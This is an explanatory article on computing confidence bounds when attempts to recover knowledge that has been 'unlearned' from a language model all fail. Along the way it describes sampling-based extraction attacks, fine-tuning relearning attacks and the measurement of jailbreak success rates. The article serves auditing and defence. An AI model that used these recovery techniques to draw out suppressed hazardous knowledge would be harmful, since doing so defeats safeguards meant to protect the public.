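# Confidence bounds from failed attempts to recover unlearned knowledge

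## Unlearned models, recovery attacks and the problem of zero successes

Machine unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some particular knowledge but keeps the rest of its abilities. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, want this because the training text contains private details and copyrighted books, and some of what a model learns from it is dangerous. To check whether unlearning has worked, testers try to recover the knowledge. Sometimes every attempt fails. A count of zero successes is harder to interpret than it looks, but testers can use statistics to calculate an upper bound on the chance that one more attempt of the same kind would succeed.

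### What unlearning does, and how attackers undo it

The forget set is the data or questions whose content a model should lose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a common standard for success, which is that the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch would meet that standard, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) calls it infeasible for large models. Developers mostly adjust the finished model's weights (the numbers set during training) instead, with no formal guarantee that the result matches a retrained model.

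An early example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich made a model forget the Harry Potter novels. When prompted with "Ron and Hermione went", the original model wrote that they went to the Gryffindor common room, while the altered model wrote that they went to the park to play basketball. The altered model also described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

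A recovery is an attempt that gets supposedly removed knowledge out of the model. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sort the known attacks by whether they work through prompts or change the model. An extraction attack prompts the model or samples many answers without changing the weights. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model (trains it a little further), usually on a small or loosely related dataset.

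Sampling matters because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software then has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so the answers vary. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked unlearned models about a news story in which bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, got the new number 669. One model's greedy answer was a disclaimer about the BBC and external websites. Among 64 sampled answers from the same model, at least one gave the number 669. (So did one of 64 answers from a comparison model retrained without the forget set, which suggests that some apparent recoveries are lucky guesses.)

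Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a relearning attack in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained a model on Harry Potter text, made it unlearn that text, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards, it answered "Hermione Granger". The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, and less often as the unlearning went further.

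### A rate of zero in the data

The recovery rate *p* is the probability that one attempt, made in a stated way, succeeds. (Qian and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the share of forgotten items that an attack restores.) After *n* attempts without a recovery, the observed rate is 0 whether *n* is 5 or 50,000, but the true rate may be higher. For example, if a model leaks a forgotten fact in one answer out of a thousand, a tester who checks 200 answers has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no leak.

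The same arithmetic applies to tests for harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces something harmful once in a thousand requests. Such a model would produce no harmful output on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 test prompts, 73.1% of the time.

That paper takes its statistics from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand asked the question in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) quotes Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, which include a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. The 1983 article also discusses a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report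 on a new agent found no reactions in 167 patients. By Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule of thumb, 3/*n*, one can be 95% confident that the new agent's risk is at most 1.8%. That limit is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent, so 167 patients without a reaction were too few to show that the new agent was as safe as the old one.

Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was spreading fast, and some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned readers of the *British Medical Journal* that an event missing from a series of operations can still happen. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that ended in death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible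 with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100. They also cautioned that the upper limit is higher for a small series because it provides less evidence, not because the operation was more dangerous there. The same caution applies to small audits of AI models.

To show that a component is reliable, a manufacturer would normally test many copies and count the failures, which can be slow and expensive. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a textbook chapter, describes a cheaper test that the component passes only if there are no failures at all. With an unlearned model, a recovery is a success for the attacker and a failure of the system, so "zero successes" and "zero failures" describe the same data. Reliability engineers would call the resulting upper bound on the probability of recovery a zero-failure bound.

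### Trials, independence and exchangeability

The figure of 82% assumed that every answer had the same chance of leaking and that no answer affected another. Statisticians call an experiment with two possible outcomes a Bernoulli trial. Trials are independent if knowing the outcomes of some does not change the probabilities for the rest. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat sampled answers to a fixed question as independent Bernoulli trials, with leak and no leak as the outcomes, and compute an upper bound on *p* from the number of leaks. They applied the method to the model from *Who's Harry Potter?* Its greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but it still leaked under sampling, and the bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

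Independence is defined for trials at a given *p*, which a tester does not know. Exchangeability is a weaker condition that fits the tester's position better. It requires only that the joint probability of the attempts' outcomes be the same in any order. Suppose a tester has one of two equally likely models and cannot tell which. One leaks in a tenth of its answers, and the other never leaks. Before any test, the chance that the next answer leaks is 5%. After 20 clean answers, the leaky model is the less likely explanation, and the chance has fallen to about 1.1%. The answers are therefore not independent from the tester's point of view, because earlier answers change the odds for later ones. This dependence is why a tester can learn from a run of failures. The answers are still exchangeable, because their order makes no difference.

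The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the example is typical. If an unlimited series of yes-or-no attempts is exchangeable, it behaves like a series of independent trials at one unknown rate. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes this as a mixture of coin-tossing experiments. It is as if someone had drawn one coin from a bag of differently biased coins and kept tossing it. The theorem gives testers a reason to speak of a single recovery rate, although they see only individual attempts.

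The word "unlimited" is needed because a finite set of exchangeable attempts may not behave like flips of a coin drawn from a bag. If an attacker has two candidate passwords, exactly one of them right, and tries them in random order, the two attempts are exchangeable, but if one fails the other is certain to work. Exchangeability can also fail, for instance when some answers share a question or when an attacker chooses each attack based on the last result.

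### What "95% confidence" promises

An upper bound, *U*, is the highest recovery rate that the data do not exclude at a stated confidence level. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing AI evaluators, gives an example with no false positives among 20 components and a 95% upper limit of 13.9%. If the true rate were 13.9%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false positives among 20 components, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller.

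The 95% describes the method. If many testers each make 20 independent attempts and compute a bound in the same way, whatever number of recoveries they see, at least 95% of them will get a bound that is no lower than the true rate. Concluding that any particular bound therefore has a 95% probability of being right is a mistake that *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the fundamental confidence fallacy. For example, if every model in a batch has a recovery rate of 20%, about 1% of the testers will see no recovery in 20 attempts and report an upper bound of 13.9%, and all of those reports will be wrong. The method still meets its 95% guarantee because the other 99% of testers get bounds above 20%.

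*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies with thousands of participants, found that misreadings of confidence intervals are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* goes further and argues that the meaning of a confidence interval becomes impossible to describe once actual numbers are filled in. That seems too pessimistic when every attempt has failed, because the bound then has a simple meaning. If the true success rate were above *U*, the probability of seeing no successes in that many attempts would be below 5%.

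A 95% Bayesian credible bound is the value that *p* lies below with 95% probability, which is the statement people want to make. To calculate it, the analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution for *p* that reflects what was known before the test, and updates it with the data. The bound therefore depends on the prior. For the 167 contrast-agent patients, Winkler and colleagues started from a prior centered on the old agent's known risk and got a bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of thumb. Whether 0.11% is the better bound depends on how well the old agent's risk predicts the new one's. Similarly, an auditor of an unlearned model has to ask how well earlier models predict the one being tested.

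### Three claims that a clean record might support

Testers who report that they recovered nothing could mean any of the following:

- The recovery rate is low when someone attacks the model in the way the testers did.
- No attack of any kind would bring the knowledge back.
- The knowledge is gone from the model.

If the knowledge is gone, no attack should recover it, except by a lucky guess or by teaching it afresh, so the recovery rate under any particular procedure should also be low. But a low rate under one procedure doesn't imply that every other attack would fail or that the knowledge is gone, and a zero-failure bound applies only to the rate under the procedure tested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* accordingly restricts its limit of 13.9% to the sampling frame, the defined population from which the cases come, and disclaims any guarantee for types of component outside it.

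An experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows how badly one recovery procedure can predict another. They made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors, then tried to recover their full names by fine-tuning. In one setting, fine-tuning on other facts about the same ten authors recovered nothing, even after many steps, but fine-tuning on name questions about different authors, in the same wording, restored the missing names after a few updates. A tester who had tried only the related facts would have been correct to report zero successes, but wrong to conclude that fine-tuning does not work on this model. Reisizadeh and colleagues offer an unlearning method that leaks almost nothing in 128 sampled answers per question on one benchmark. That is a strong result about sampling, but a claim about fine-tuning would need fine-tuning attempts.

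Clean answers are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from inside the model. Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of unlearned models. After each of the major unlearning methods they tested, the classifiers could still tell which texts belonged to the forget set. This does not prove that anyone could extract the content, because a model may recognize a text without being able to recite it. But the amount of leftover information correlated with how vulnerable the models were to known reconstruction attacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most methods based on gradients (the signals that steer training) as "behavioral suppression", meaning that the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting but the knowledge may persist in its weights.

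### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor receives an unlearned model from its developer and samples 200 answers to each of 400 questions about the forget set, for a total of 80,000 answers. None of them contains the forgotten knowledge. The auditor then carries out 20 fine-tuning runs, each starting from the unlearned model, and tests the model again after every run. None of the runs recovers the knowledge either. There are zero successes, but the number of trials could be 80,000 answers, 400 questions or 20 runs, and the upper bound on the recovery rate depends heavily on which of these the auditor can justify using.

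## Deciding what counts as an attempt and as a recovery

The auditor in the invented example will be tempted to count each sampled answer as a trial, because the largest number of trials gives the lowest upper bound. Writing a plan before the first attempt removes the temptation. The plan needs to specify the trial unit (what one attempt is), the scoring rule (what counts as a recovery), the sampling frame, the decoding settings, the number of attempts and the confidence level. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur recommends publishing such a plan so that nobody can redefine the test after seeing the results.

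The plan should state the number of attempts, because a tester who may stop at any time can stop when the results look favorable. It should also state the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, because a two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit than a one-sided 95% bound from the same data. The unit, the scoring rule, the frame and the decoding settings need more thought, because each changes the recovery rate itself.

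### Four units and four rates

| Unit | Number in the invented audit | The recovery rate *p* is the chance that |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | 80,000 | one answer to a randomly chosen question contains the forgotten knowledge |
| Question | 400 | a randomly chosen question yields at least one recovery in 200 answers |
| Fine-tuning run | 20 | one run, with data and settings chosen in the stated way, brings the knowledge back |
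| Campaign | 0 | an attacker with stated skills, access and budget gets the knowledge out at some point |

These rates can differ widely. If each answer to a question has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 200 answers is 87%. A rate per question therefore means little without the number of answers per question. Similarly, for fine-tuning runs, the plan has to state how many leaked answers after fine-tuning make a run a recovery. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt may depend on earlier replies.

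Researchers often mix up units when they study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the rate is normally the share of goals that an attacker reaches. They discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 answers to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

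The number of answers sampled per request can also determine whether a test finds any successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, their strictest method for this test found at least one success for half of the requests. These results are compatible. By the rule of thumb 3/*n*, 50 answers without a success only limit the success rate per answer to about 6%, and a rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce at least one success in 100 answers for half of the requests.

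One remedy is to report success rates both per attempt and per scenario. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for tests with Shade, an automated attacker. In areas such as hacking and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), an audit of deletion from an assistant's memory, includes a table with a separate denominator for each thing it counts (records, histories, probes and answers).

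Kaur gives an example of what happens when a report leaves this out. In 2023, Anthropic published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, for Claude 2. Testers used 328 prompts, and for four of them the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and users would want to know the rate per response. Nobody can calculate that rate from the card, because it does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be anything from 4 to 20, for a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card also reports that about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were harmful. Harmful responses were evidently concentrated in certain prompts, so the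 1,640 responses were not independent trials.

A count of zero makes such a mix-up harder to spot, because the numerator is 0 whether one counts questions or answers. In the invented audit, the denominators differ by a factor of 200, and so do the upper bounds.

### Where the questions come from

The plan should describe the sampling frame precisely enough for someone else to draw from it. "Questions about the forget set" is too vague because it doesn't specify what language the questions are in or how they are worded.

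Both the script and the wording of a question can affect whether an attempt recovers unlearned knowledge. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested unlearned models in 174 combinations of language and script. In one case they unlearned facts about a fictitious author using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. For a question about the author's genre, the probability that the model gave to the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. An auditor who used only Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet could have collected a long run of failures and a low bound on the recovery rate, and that bound would have been correct for those questions. Rewording a question in the same language made a smaller difference. After unlearning, the right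 answer had a probability of 0.827 when an English request began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when the same request began "What is the full name".

More attempts from the same frame do not help with this problem. Kaur shows why with an extreme case in which all the harmful behavior comes from a type of prompt that the test almost never draws but real users almost always send. The test will nearly always detect no harmful behavior, even though nearly every real use produces it.

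### Decoding settings and the design of the leak@k study

Two settings control how much a model's sampled answers vary. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of possible next words, so unlikely words appear more often. Top-p (unrelated to the recovery rate *p*) limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability passes a threshold. At a top-p of 0.2, the model always picks the most likely word if its probability is above 20%.

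Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much these settings matter on three public benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about fictitious authors, including 400 about the 20 authors the models had to forget. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news stories. From WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, they used 200 biology prompts. They sampled 200 answers to every question. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. With a yes-or-no scorer, it is the chance that at least one of *k* answers leaks.

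If *c* of the 200 answers leaked, the estimate for one question is 1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*)/C(200, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. One leak gives an estimate of 0.005 for *k* = 1 and 0.64 for *k* = 128. If there are no leaks, the estimate is 0 for every *k* up to 200, so the tester still needs an upper bound.

On TOFU, a top-p of 0.2 kept leakage almost constant even at a temperature of 1, and additional answers made little difference. Raising top-p to 1 produced leaks even at a temperature of 0.2. An auditor who collected 80,000 answers at a top-p of 0.2 would have many near-copies of the greedy answers and would learn little more than by asking each question once.

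Average leak rates can hide the effect of decoding settings. One unlearned model leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of answers under free sampling. These averages are close because sampling raised the leak rate from zero to 10.7% on questions with a clean greedy answer and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the others. A tester who relied on greedy decoding would have passed 81% of the questions and missed the leaks that sampling revealed in them.

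### The scoring rule defines the rate

A recovery rate depends on both the model and the scoring rule. As Kaur puts it, the rule defines what the tester counts as a recovery, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers produces a higher *p* for the same model.

The choice of scorer can change the result greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tried a jailbreak called DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in a science-fiction story, in 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models). A trained classifier found no successes, while a language model following written scoring instructions found 56. Someone using only the classifier could have reported an upper bound of about 2% on the attack's success rate, although the language model's count gives a rate of 37%. Nguyen and colleagues add that disagreement alone does not show which scorer is wrong. To find out, people have to label a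 set of answers independently.

In unlearning research the common scorers measure different things:

- Word overlap, usually a score called ROUGE-L, compares the wording of the answer with that of a reference answer.
- Entailment scoring uses a second model to check whether the answer implies the reference answer.
- A model judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and gives a verdict.

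Overlap scores can misclassify answers when the secret is a small part of a long sentence. One TOFU question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the reference answer is that she "predominantly writes in Historical Fiction". In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model answered in almost the same words but said fantasy. The answer is wrong and reveals nothing, but its overlap score was 0.8 out of 1. Entailment and the judge both gave it 0. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. Asked which language another fictitious author writes in, an unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." This reveals the secret, but the overlap score was 0.20. No cut-off on the overlap score can classify both answers correctly, because the harmless one scores higher than the leak.

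*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found the same weakness across 360 queries, where word overlap matched human judgments poorly and a model judge matched them almost perfectly. Changing the scorer also changed which unlearning methods ranked highest. Reisizadeh and colleagues still used overlap for MUSE-News, where the reference answers are short keywords such as a bus number, so searching for the keyword is close to what a human checker would do.

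Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge that a model reveals in a written answer. One model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on WMDP picked a wrong option but gave away sensitive information when it wrote out its answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models with the same multiple-choice results can differ greatly on open answers. That study scored the open answers by entailment and checked the scores against a larger entailment model and a model judge. Its main comparisons held under all three, which gives some support for using entailment, although all three scorers could make the same mistake.

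The judge also needs instructions for grading answers. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether the answer conveyed the essential information. For WMDP they used three grades, with 3 for an answer that explicitly supports the correct one, 2 for an answer that shows relevant knowledge but falls short of that, and 1 for nothing useful. The plan has to specify which grades count as a recovery, because a run of 200 answers with no 3s and twelve 2s has no recoveries if only a 3 counts, but twelve if a 2 counts as well.

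An auditor should also state how they handle flags that look mistaken. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for single attempts, if a scorer catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the expected measured rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true success rate. Missed recoveries make a count of zero less informative, but an auditor can correct the upper bound for them. False alarms matter because there are so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one clean answer in 1,000 would raise about 80 flags in 80,000 answers, even if the model never leaked.

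So an auditor will often count zero recoveries only after people have read the flagged answers and dismissed them. This is legitimate if the plan specifies who reads them and by what standard, but letting the developer decide case by case is dangerous. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* offers a reasonable model, in which reviewers read 19 outputs that a judge had flagged and 19 that it had cleared. Of the flagged outputs, 15 were real disclosures, 3 were not and 1 was ambiguous. None of the cleared outputs was a disclosure. The paper also warns against estimating a disclosure rate from these 38 outputs, because the judge's verdicts determined which ones the reviewers saw.

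### Lucky guesses and broken models

Even a good scorer can count a lucky guess as a recovery. Reisizadeh and colleagues gave the TOFU test to a model retrained without the forget set. It had never seen the forgotten authors, so its right answers were guesses. Scored by entailment, it still "leaked" at a rate of 0.169 with one try and 0.622 with 128. Many of the questions ask for things like a genre or a language, which have a limited number of plausible answers.

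This changes what finding no recoveries would mean. If the invented audit had used TOFU's 400 questions under the same sampling settings, a model with no knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors would have produced around 13,500 apparent recoveries in 80,000 answers. Finding none would be a reason to suspect the scorer or the model. The method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose reaches 0.041 over 128 tries, far below the retrained model. They present this as a success, and it is one if leaks are the only concern. But the usual standard is that an unlearned model should behave like a retrained one. By that standard the method overshoots, because its model avoids right answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess. Skow and colleagues include the comparison with a retrained model in their measure. A score of 0 means the model has as much access to the facts as one trained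 without them, and 1 means it has as much as the original. Some of their unlearned models scored below 0.

An auditor can reduce the number of correct guesses by asking for things that are hard to guess, such as full names and exact dates, and can measure how often they still occur by giving the same test to a model that never saw the data. The original model, before unlearning, is a useful second control. On TOFU it leaked at a rate of 0.886 over 128 tries, so we would expect about 11% of the questions to produce no recovery even though the model was supposed to have the knowledge. These questions add to the count of attempts but are unlikely to reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning.

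*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises AI agents, describes this mistake in an earlier version of its own calculations. The system had accepted no defective programs in testing. The earlier version used all 271 test programs to calculate an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of such errors, but 62 of the programs were not defective and could not have produced the error. Using only the 209 defective programs, the bound was 1.8%.

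The two controls together show how much evidence a clean question provides. Over 128 tries, a randomly chosen TOFU question stays clean 38% of the time with the retrained model and 11% of the time with the original. A clean question is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the model never had the knowledge as if it still has all of it. More generally, Kaur points out that if a procedure succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failures provide no evidence.

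A model can also pass because it no longer works. Li and colleagues show a model that answered a question about a man's parents by repeating the word "always". It scored 0.00 on all three of the benchmark's leakage measures. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that one unlearning method left a model producing gibberish. Its answer to a question about contaminated peanuts drifted into a request for a product review of a kitchen appliance. The model's judged leakage was zero. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the model chose it 94.2% of the time.

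An upper bound computed from this model's answers would be valid, because gibberish does not reveal the unlearned knowledge. But the model has also lost the abilities it was meant to keep, and the gibberish does not show what the model would do if a little fine-tuning made it fluent again. Skow and colleagues stop every unlearning method at the first point where it has removed enough, so that no method is rewarded for ruining the model, and their judge puts gibberish in a separate category. An audit could do the same, and report how the model handles ordinary questions alongside the number of recoveries.

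### What to publish

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to compute a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one reported result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents described how strongly results from related attempts depended on one another. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the review is a poor guide to current practice.

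Kaur's proposed remedy is a template that a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Its name, and the kind of attack it stands for |
| Elicitation procedure | Fixed prompts, an adaptive campaign or something else |
| Trial unit | Prompt, campaign or repetition of the whole procedure |
| Nominal sample size, *n* | Exact number of independent trials in that unit |
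| Event count | Exact number of harmful results, in the same unit |
| Generations per prompt, *m* | Exact number, if more than one |
| Intra-cluster correlation, *ρ* | An estimate from the run, or an upper limit |
| Effective sample size | *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], a rough equivalent in independent trials |
| Upper confidence bound | Exact 95% bound from the nominal sample size and event count |
| Clustering-adjusted bound | A bound from a statistical model of the dependence, not from the effective sample size |
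| Minimum detectable effect | The smallest difference the test should detect, fixed in advance |
| Observed power | The chance of detecting that difference, and whether the test is one-sided |
| Evidentiary threshold | How strong the evidence must be, with the costs and prior odds behind that choice |
| Elicitation rate if risk is elevated | How often the procedure works on a model known to have the capability |
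| Elicitation rate if risk is acceptable | How often it works on an acceptable model, or a limit on this |
| Discrimination per trial | How much one failed trial separates the two cases, in bits |
| Likelihood ratio | How much all the failed trials together separate them |
| Claim licensed | The strongest claim that the design supports |
| Distributional coverage | How far the test prompts are from each kind of real use |
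| Semantic consistency | How well results hold up when the prompts change form |
| Out-of-distribution gap | How well attacks from families held out of the test succeed |
| Position relative to boundary | Whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out |

Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting what a laboratory already has. That is true of the counts, but the two elicitation rates require control models, and Kaur concedes that the rate for an acceptable model is hard to estimate. The template also has no row for the scoring rule or the decoding settings, though Kaur says the scoring rule helps determine the rate. An unlearning audit should add both, along with the judge's exact instructions and the results of any human check on its verdicts.

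## Computing the upper bound when every attempt has failed

In the invented audit, the auditor sampled 200 answers to one question, and none contained the unlearned knowledge. If the software draws each answer afresh from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, the answers are independent and each has the same unknown probability *p* of containing that knowledge. Calculating the upper bound *U* requires only these two assumptions.

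### From a clean run to a bound

At a leak rate of *p*, one answer is clean with probability 1 − *p*. Because the answers are independent, *n* answers are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises. For 200 answers, it is 37% at a leak rate of 0.5%, 13% at 1% and 1.8% at 2%. So 200 clean answers are quite compatible with a leak rate of 1%, but would be surprising at 2%.

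The tester has to decide how large a surprise rules a rate out. Call that probability α. For 95% confidence, α is 5%. Setting the probability of a clean run equal to α gives

(1 − *U*)^*n* = α,

and solving for *U* gives

*U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 200 and α = 0.05, *U* is 1.49%.

The upper bound grows slowly as the confidence level rises. The same 200 answers give a bound of 1.14% at 90% confidence, 2.28% at 99% and 3.39% at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% makes α fifty times smaller but only a little more than doubles the bound.

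The number of attempts matters far more. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* bases its limit of 13.9% on 20 components with no false positives. It also splits the same test into 54 cases, again with no false positives, which gives a limit of 5.4%. The paper labels the finer count as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components, which pass because 13.9% is below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. This is the right choice, since splitting the cases more finely adds no new components.

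### The rule of three

The rule of thumb 3/*n* follows from the exact formula. Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − *U*) = ln(α)/*n*. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(α) is −2.996. When *U* is small, ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U*, so *U* is about 3/*n*. Students derive the rule in much this way in a University of Helsinki exercise sheet, as a first-order approximation to 1 − α^(1/*n*). The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 2.3 for 90%.

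The approximation is always higher than the exact bound, so a tester who uses it never reports a bound that is too low. The excess is about 1.5/*n* of the exact bound, or 5% at 30 attempts and 1% at 200. With very few attempts the approximation becomes useless. For five failed attempts it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, and for two it gives 150%.

Applied to the counts in the invented audit, the two formulas give these 95% bounds:

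| What the auditor counts | *n* | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning runs | 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| Answers to one question | 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| Questions | 400 | 0.746% | 0.750% |
| All sampled answers | 80,000 | 0.00374% | 0.00375% |

The difference between the last two columns hardly matters, but the choice of row changes the bound by a factor of up to 3,700. The last row also assumes that all 80,000 answers are independent trials with a single leak rate, which is doubtful because each question has 200 answers.

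*A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) gives approximations that stay within α/3 of the exact limit at the 5% and 1% levels. It covers the opposite case, where every trial succeeds. A modified rule may help someone working by hand with a small sample, but anyone with a calculator can use the exact formula.

### The Clopper–Pearson limit

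An auditor does not know in advance that the count will be zero, so the plan should name a method that works for any count. The usual one dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. After *k* recoveries in *n* attempts, the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer recoveries would occur with probability α. In practice, software finds this rate as a quantile of a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

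*U* = the (1 − α) quantile of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

The Beta distribution comes from treating each of the *n* attempts as a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which counts as a recovery if it is at most *p*. More than *k* attempts are recoveries exactly when the (*k* + 1)th smallest number is at most *p*. That number follows a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution, so the probability of *k* or fewer recoveries is α when *p* is the (1 − α) quantile of that distribution.

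When *k* = 0, the distribution is Beta(1, *n*), and a value drawn from it is at most *x* with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*. Setting this probability equal to 1 − α and solving for *x* gives *U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*) again. With 200 answers, a single leak would raise the 95% upper limit from 1.49% to 2.35%.

Statisticians call this limit exact because it holds with at least the stated confidence for every possible value of *p*. Often the confidence is higher than stated. With 200 attempts, for instance, the lowest possible bound is 1.49%, so the bound cannot be too low if the true rate is 1%. The risk that the bound is too low comes close to 5% only when the true rate is just above one of the possible bounds, such as 1.49% for no leaks or 2.35% for one.

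This caution makes exact intervals longer. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) compares them with approximate intervals that reach the stated confidence only on average over the possible values of *p*, and finds that the exact method needs a larger sample to reach the same expected length. The exact method is still the better choice for an audit, because the audited model has a single, unknown recovery rate, and an approximate method may fall short of the stated confidence at that rate.

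### One-sided and two-sided limits

Each limit of a two-sided 95% interval may be wrong 2.5% of the time. A one-sided 95% upper bound may be wrong 5% of the time, so it is lower than the two-sided upper limit. For no recoveries in *n* = 200 attempts, the one-sided bound is 1.49% (roughly 3/*n*) and the two-sided upper limit is 1.83% (roughly 3.7/*n*).

Both figures are correct, but they are easy to confuse because both are labeled "95%". Many statistical programs print the two-sided interval by default. Its upper end is a 97.5% bound, so a tester who quotes it as a 95% bound is being more cautious than a true 95% bound requires. Scholten and colleagues explain in an appendix that their leakage measure uses only the upper limit and can therefore use the whole of α.

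The plan should specify before the first attempt whether the tester will report a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. After a run with no recoveries, the lower limit is 0 and cannot be wrong. But if the tester reports a one-sided bound in that case and a two-sided interval otherwise, the total error rate can reach 7.5%, with 5% from runs with no recoveries and 2.5% from lower limits that are too high.

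### Formulas that fail at zero

Many introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval, which is based on the normal distribution. It takes the observed rate *r* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If there are no recoveries, *r* is 0 and so is the square root. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 however few attempts the tester made, which wrongly implies that recovery is impossible.

If a model leaks in 0.5% of its answers, 37% of testers who sample 200 answers will see no leak. All of them will compute a 95% Wald interval of zero width that misses the true rate, although only 5% of such intervals should miss. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing control software without access to its internals, rejects the Wald interval for this reason. It calls such approximations "strictly unsafe" for critical reliability guarantees and uses the Clopper–Pearson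 limit instead.

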